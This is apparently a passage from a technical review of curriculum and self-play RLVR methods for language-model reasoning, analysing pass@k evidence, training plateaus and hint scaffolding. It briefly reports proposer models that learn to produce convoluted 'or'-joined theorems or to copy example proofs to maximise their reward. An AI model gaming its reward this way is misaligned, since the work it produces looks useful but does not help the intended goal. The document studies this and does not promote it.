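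More evidence comes from formal mathematics, where the Lean proof checker verifies every proof, so there are no pseudo-labels that could be wrong. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". These convoluted theorems didn't help the solver with the target problems, so a proposer can evidently make a curriculum unhelpful even when every answer is checked correctly.

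Variety probably does cause some of the improvement, at least in larger models, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### How long does the improvement last?

Most of these papers report three to five rounds, and a round can be short. In R-Diverse, five rounds add up to only 75 solver updates. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six methods for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. All six improved, leveled off and then declined. Four of them are shown here:

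| Method | Best round | Best score | Score in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 4 | 43.0 | 28.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.3 | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.7 | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.9 | 45.5 |

R-Diverse scored higher than R-Zero, but it peaked one round earlier and then lost just as much, 4.4 points. In this test, its memory of old questions raised the score without delaying the decline. (The paper labels these scores as accuracy on MATH, but it also gives the untrained model 68% on MATH, so the label is probably wrong.)

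The basic loop declined even though it checked answers against the correct ones. The solver's answers also became less varied. Among eight attempts at a problem, the average number of different correct solutions fell from 2.6 in round 4 to 1.4 in round 15.

Common measures of variety, such as the share of distinct phrases, did not signal the decline. Wang and colleagues propose a different measure. They train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is to predict. Stopping when this difference stayed close to zero for two rounds gave an average score of 46.3 across the six methods, compared with 39.0 after 15 rounds. Using a labelled validation set to decide when to stop gave a slightly higher score of 47.0. The measure compares each round only with the one before, so it could miss the repetition if a proposer alternated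 between two old themes.

Problems from outside sources can extend the improvement. Wang and colleagues gained another 2.1 points by adding selected problems from existing collections after their own method had stopped.

In the longest run, which used Lean, Bailey and colleagues gave the proposer unsolved problems from a fixed list of 3,323 and asked for a simpler, related version of each. A copy of the starting model, called the Guide, scored how relevant and clearly stated each new theorem was. After 200 rounds, the solver was still proving more problems from the list. When the proposer was not updated, the solver soon had nothing left to learn from the proposer's theorems. The team also read theorems from a long trial run and revised the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found.

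Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show that the set of proved theorems can in principle grow exponentially if theorems form a well-connected network and the proposer moves through it at random. But real proposers tend to drift toward artificially complex theorems, so Chen and Li add a measure of diversity for the proposer to increase.

Good examples can also reduce variety if the proposer learns to copy them. In the Lean experiments in *CompassPlay*, the reward favored theorems whose proofs would change the solver in the same direction as proofs it had already found. The proposer's prompt included some of those proofs, and the proposer learned to copy them. A novelty bonus reduced the copying. With it, the method proved as many theorems as training with a difficulty reward did in 150 rounds, using 40% fewer GPU-hours.

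## Can a curriculum teach a model what it could not solve before?

A curriculum can take a model from almost never solving a type of problem to solving it often. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how often the model succeeded before training, which is hard to measure when successes are rare. The clearest reported gains on problems that models had failed hundreds of times come from a curriculum that also used worked solutions from a teacher model, so they are weak evidence that choosing or ordering tasks is enough to produce such gains.

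### Why count many attempts?

Pass@1, a model's accuracy with one attempt per problem, can rise because the model has learned to solve new problems or because it more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, helps distinguish the two. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows three invented problems before and after training.

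| Problem | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% → 50% | 99.4% → 100% |
| B | 0.001% → 5% | 0.3% → 100% |
| C | 1% → 0.001% | 92% → 0.3% |

Pass@1 improves most on Problem A, but the model could already solve that problem before training if it tried often enough. Problem B is the only one the model learned to solve through training. The model could solve Problem C before training but not after, although its pass@1 fell by only one point.

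A large k also makes a lucky guess more likely. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

### Do base models catch up?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by RLVR. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The trained models had higher pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, when k was small. Once k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Absolute Zero Reasoner's pass@k curves have a similar shape.

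To check for lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR mostly makes existing solutions easier to sample, while learning from a stronger model's solutions can add new ones. Their results are good evidence about typical RLVR runs. But their GRPO runs in mathematics used problems from GSM8K and MATH, and a base model can already solve nearly all MATH problems in a few hundred attempts. The model had little to discover in those runs, so they don't show what training on well-chosen harder tasks could achieve.

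### Zero probability and very small probability

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the zero-probability argument that Chae and colleagues make about AZR. The general argument implies that the trained model can't solve any problem that was impossible for the starting model, even with unlimited attempts.

The theorem assumes that some answers have a probability of exactly zero and that the model trains only on its own samples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold, because a language model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

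A model may be able to produce a correct answer, but too rarely for training to find it. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it appears in about one of every 1,250 groups of eight rollouts. At 1 in a billion, it appears in about one of every 125 million groups, more than any training run would sample.

A second theorem covers these rare answers. It limits the probability that a rare answer can have after an update, provided that the model before the update is still close to the starting model. Without added exploration, the limit is

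e^β(τ + √(2δ)),

where τ is the threshold for calling an answer rare, β is the strength of the reward, and δ is the largest allowed KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. This limit is strict only when δ is tiny. At δ = 0.01, it still allows a rare answer to reach a probability of at least 14%, and at δ = 0.5 it exceeds 1 and excludes nothing. Some training methods, including *DAPO*, don't penalize this distance at all.

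The argument also covers only one question at a time, whereas a curriculum works by training on other questions. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting the whole solution right is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 80%, that chance becomes 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though the model never had to sample the full solution during training.

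Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment worked much like this, with smaller graphs as the shorter problems. It is some of the best evidence that the right tasks can bring a new problem type within reach, and it needed no ordering. (The implicit curriculum in a random mix can have the same effect.)

It is difficult to prove that a model couldn't solve a problem beforehand. If n independent attempts all fail, the pass rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence:

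| Failed attempts in a row | Highest plausible pass rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 8,192 | 0.04% |

### What does training gain and lose?

Wu and colleagues also counted the problems that models could solve before and after RLVR. For ProRL-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they allowed up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each of the others. The original and trained versions both solved 2,400 problems, and neither solved 805. The trained version solved 36 that the original didn't, but failed on 163 that the original solved. If training hadn't changed the model, chance would still produce some gains and losses, but they should be roughly equal in number. Total losses exceeded total gains for every model they tested, from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

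The results on individual puzzle types were more varied. The table compares ProRL-1.5B with its starting model.

| Task | pass@1, before → after | Large k | pass@k at that k, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring a 20-vertex graph | 0% → 88% | 4,096 | 90% → 100% |
| ARC-1D | 1% → 4% | 2,048 | 57% → 68% |
| Boxnet | 2% → 10% | 16,384 | 35% → 49% |
| Counting legs | 4% → 28% | 1,024 | 40% → 30% |
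| Family relationships | 14% → 84% | 1,024 | 100% → 88% |

The starting model solved 90% of the graph coloring puzzles when it had enough attempts, even though the skill looks completely new at pass@1. ARC-1D and Boxnet are better candidates for new ability, because the trained model kept its lead at large k. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to combine steps it could already do separately, or to write answers in the required format. They adjusted the scoring to accept several formats, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

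The basic idea of RLVR doesn't predict the losses. The paper proves that if training simply multiplied the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, pass@k could not fall at any k. But real training uses limited samples and changes parameters that all questions share, so it can make a rare solution rarer while making a common one more likely.

More training can make this worse. During a *DAPO* run on another 1.5-billion-parameter model, the number of OlympiadBench problems gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. Pass@256 ended at 79.7%, down from 88.0% before training. A trainer who looked only at pass@1 could easily miss the decline.

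### Does E2H extend what a model can solve?

Parashar and colleagues claim that E2H Reasoner lets models solve tasks they previously couldn't, and that it outperforms base models even at higher k. They tested models trained on MATH on two harder sets of competition problems. They mainly compare E2H Reasoner with plain GRPO on a random mix.

| Model and training | AIME24, pass@1 | AIME24, pass@32 | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@32 |
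|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, random mix | 3.3 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SEC | 3.3 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Gaussian | 6.7 | 16.7 | 8.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, cosine | 6.7 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3B, random mix | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3B, SEC | 3.3 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3B, Gaussian | 3.3 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3B, cosine | 6.7 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |

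On AIME24, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 16.7% at pass@32 with either E2H schedule and 10.0% with the random mix. This is the difference between solving five problems and solving three, which could easily be luck. The OlympiadBench results are more convincing because both schedules beat the random mix with both models.

But beating a random mix doesn't show that E2H taught the model something new. If ordinary RLVR leaves a model unable to solve some problems that the base model could, a schedule could score higher just by losing fewer of them. The table has no scores for the untrained models, and even if it did, 32 attempts might be too few for them to catch up. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, catching up sometimes took hundreds of attempts.

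The untrained models' scores of zero on longer Blocksworld plans don't settle the question either. Those tests used a temperature of 0, so the model gave only its most likely answer to each puzzle. A model can fail every puzzle this way and still solve some when it samples many answers.

### A curriculum built around pass@k

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a curriculum specifically to raise pass@k at large k. It runs for three rounds, each with three stages:

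1. **Find the limit.** The model answers each training problem up to 256 times, with three random seeds. The average number of attempts before the first success determines the problem's group: easy (1), medium (2–8), hard (9–32), frontier (33–256) or beyond (no success in 256).
2. **Add worked solutions.** A teacher model writes solutions to 20–43 frontier and beyond problems, mostly those nearest the boundaries of these groups. The model trains on them with supervised fine-tuning.
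3. **Practice.** The model trains with GRPO on a chosen range of groups, such as medium to beyond. The range should include many hard problems but still enough solvable ones to provide rewards.

The second stage addresses the sparse-reward problem. A beyond problem probably has a pass rate below 1.2%, so at least nine in ten groups of eight rollouts would contain no success. If the worked solutions raise the pass rate to even 10%, more than half of the groups will contain both successes and failures.

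Cai and colleagues trained five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 1,948 problems from *DAPO*'s collection. The scores below are pass@256 averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum | Groups used in rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 | Beyond only; frontier and beyond; all |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 | Medium to beyond; beyond only; frontier and beyond |
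| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 | Medium to beyond in every round |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 | Medium to beyond twice; beyond only |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 | All; frontier and beyond twice |

On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem before training, 226 became solvable. In 38 other cases, the problem went from solvable to unsolved.

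These gains may be overstated. A second table in the paper lists three of the AIME scores as 10 points lower. With those values, the average gain over the untrained models falls to 7.8 points, and the paper's method is practically level with ordinary RLVR on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The scores before training are also suspiciously low. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 83.3%. Those tests allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, and answers on AIME 2024 averaged about 16,000. Cai and colleagues don't state their token limit. If it was much shorter, it could have cut off many answers, and the curriculum might have raised scores partly by teaching models to finish within the limit.

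### Is it the order or the teacher?

The reported gains can't come mainly from an easy-to-hard order, because several models didn't train in that order. Qwen3-8B trained on the same difficulty range in all three rounds and gained the most over its untrained version, 17 points, though ordinary RLVR produced 14 of those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained first on only the problems it had never solved, then on easier ones as well.

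In that first round, the model trained on 25 worked solutions, then practiced only on the 113 beyond problems. Afterwards, the number of training problems in the easy group had risen from 141 to 1,070. The training probably changed a general habit, such as how the model lays out its reasoning or presents its answer, because so few hard problems are unlikely to have taught it to solve hundreds of easier ones.

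A comparison by Wu and colleagues also suggests that the worked solutions matter. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49 OlympiadBench problems that it could not solve before in 256 attempts (pass@256), but it no longer solved 25 that it could. After reinforcement learning with DAPO, it gained 25 problems and lost 61. Yue and colleagues found the same contrast between learning from a teacher model and reinforcement learning.

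The second stage is therefore the more likely source of any new ability, but Cai and colleagues didn't test it separately. They compared their method only with the untrained models and ordinary RLVR. Two more runs would help separate the effects of the worked solutions and the changing ranges. One would use the worked solutions followed by GRPO on a random mix, and the other would use the changing ranges without worked solutions. Even in the first run, the choice of problems for the worked solutions might matter, because the teacher's solutions may help most near the limit of the model's ability.

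### Rewarding a teacher for the student's progress

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, ask whether a model can write its own curriculum for problems it can't solve. In their method, SOAR, a teacher model writes practice problems for a student model and is rewarded for the student's improvement on a set of hard problems. Their experiments use problems from mathematics benchmarks that the model had failed in all 128 attempts.

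This reward is closer to the real goal than the proposer rewards in Absolute Zero Reasoner and R-Zero, because SOAR rewards its teacher for a convoluted problem only if practicing it helps the student with the target problems.

In SOAR, a practice problem with a wrong stored answer reduces the teacher's reward only if training on it holds the student back. A flawed problem could still be useful, for example if it makes the student practice a relevant method. The target problems need reliable answers, since errors there would reward the teacher for the wrong kind of progress, so SOAR still relies on checked problems from outside the loop.

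Measuring progress is harder than measuring difficulty. A few attempts are enough to roughly estimate a task's pass rate, but SOAR has to train a student before it can measure improvement. The improvement may also be tiny at first. If practice raises the average pass rate on the hard problems from 0.5% to 1%, 200 attempts would yield only one more success on average. The teacher's reward could then depend more on luck than on the quality of its problems.

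### Making the hard problem easier

Another approach keeps the original problem but gives the model part of the solution as a hint. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), an AI teacher adjusts the length of these hints while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trains on 12,506 problems. In one block of 2,560 problems, the model failed every attempt at 575. Earlier, when the teacher had lengthened the hints for such problems, the model solved about 55–60% of them at least once the next time they came up.

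Some of that improvement would have happened without longer hints. For instance, a problem with a 5% pass rate that fails all eight rollouts in one group has a 34% chance of at least one success in the next eight. The model was also improving in the meantime. A fair test would leave the hints unchanged for a random half of the failed problems.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) breaks hard problems into smaller ones and uses the smaller ones to create new training problems of suitable difficulty. It starts with 1,250 problems that a 120-billion-parameter model failed to solve in eight attempts each, and reports that training on the new problems improves performance on the originals. Eight failures are weak evidence that a problem was beyond the model's ability, since its true pass rate could be as high as 31%. But improvement on the original problems is the right measure, because solving only the easier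 ones would not show that the model had learned what it was missing.

More successes with hints don't prove that a model can solve a problem alone, because it can learn to finish a partial solution without learning how to begin one. *AutoScaffold* therefore uses a similar check for hints, also testing the model on 200 separate problems without them. At the point described above, its score on these problems was not clearly falling, so the teacher kept the share of training with hints unchanged.
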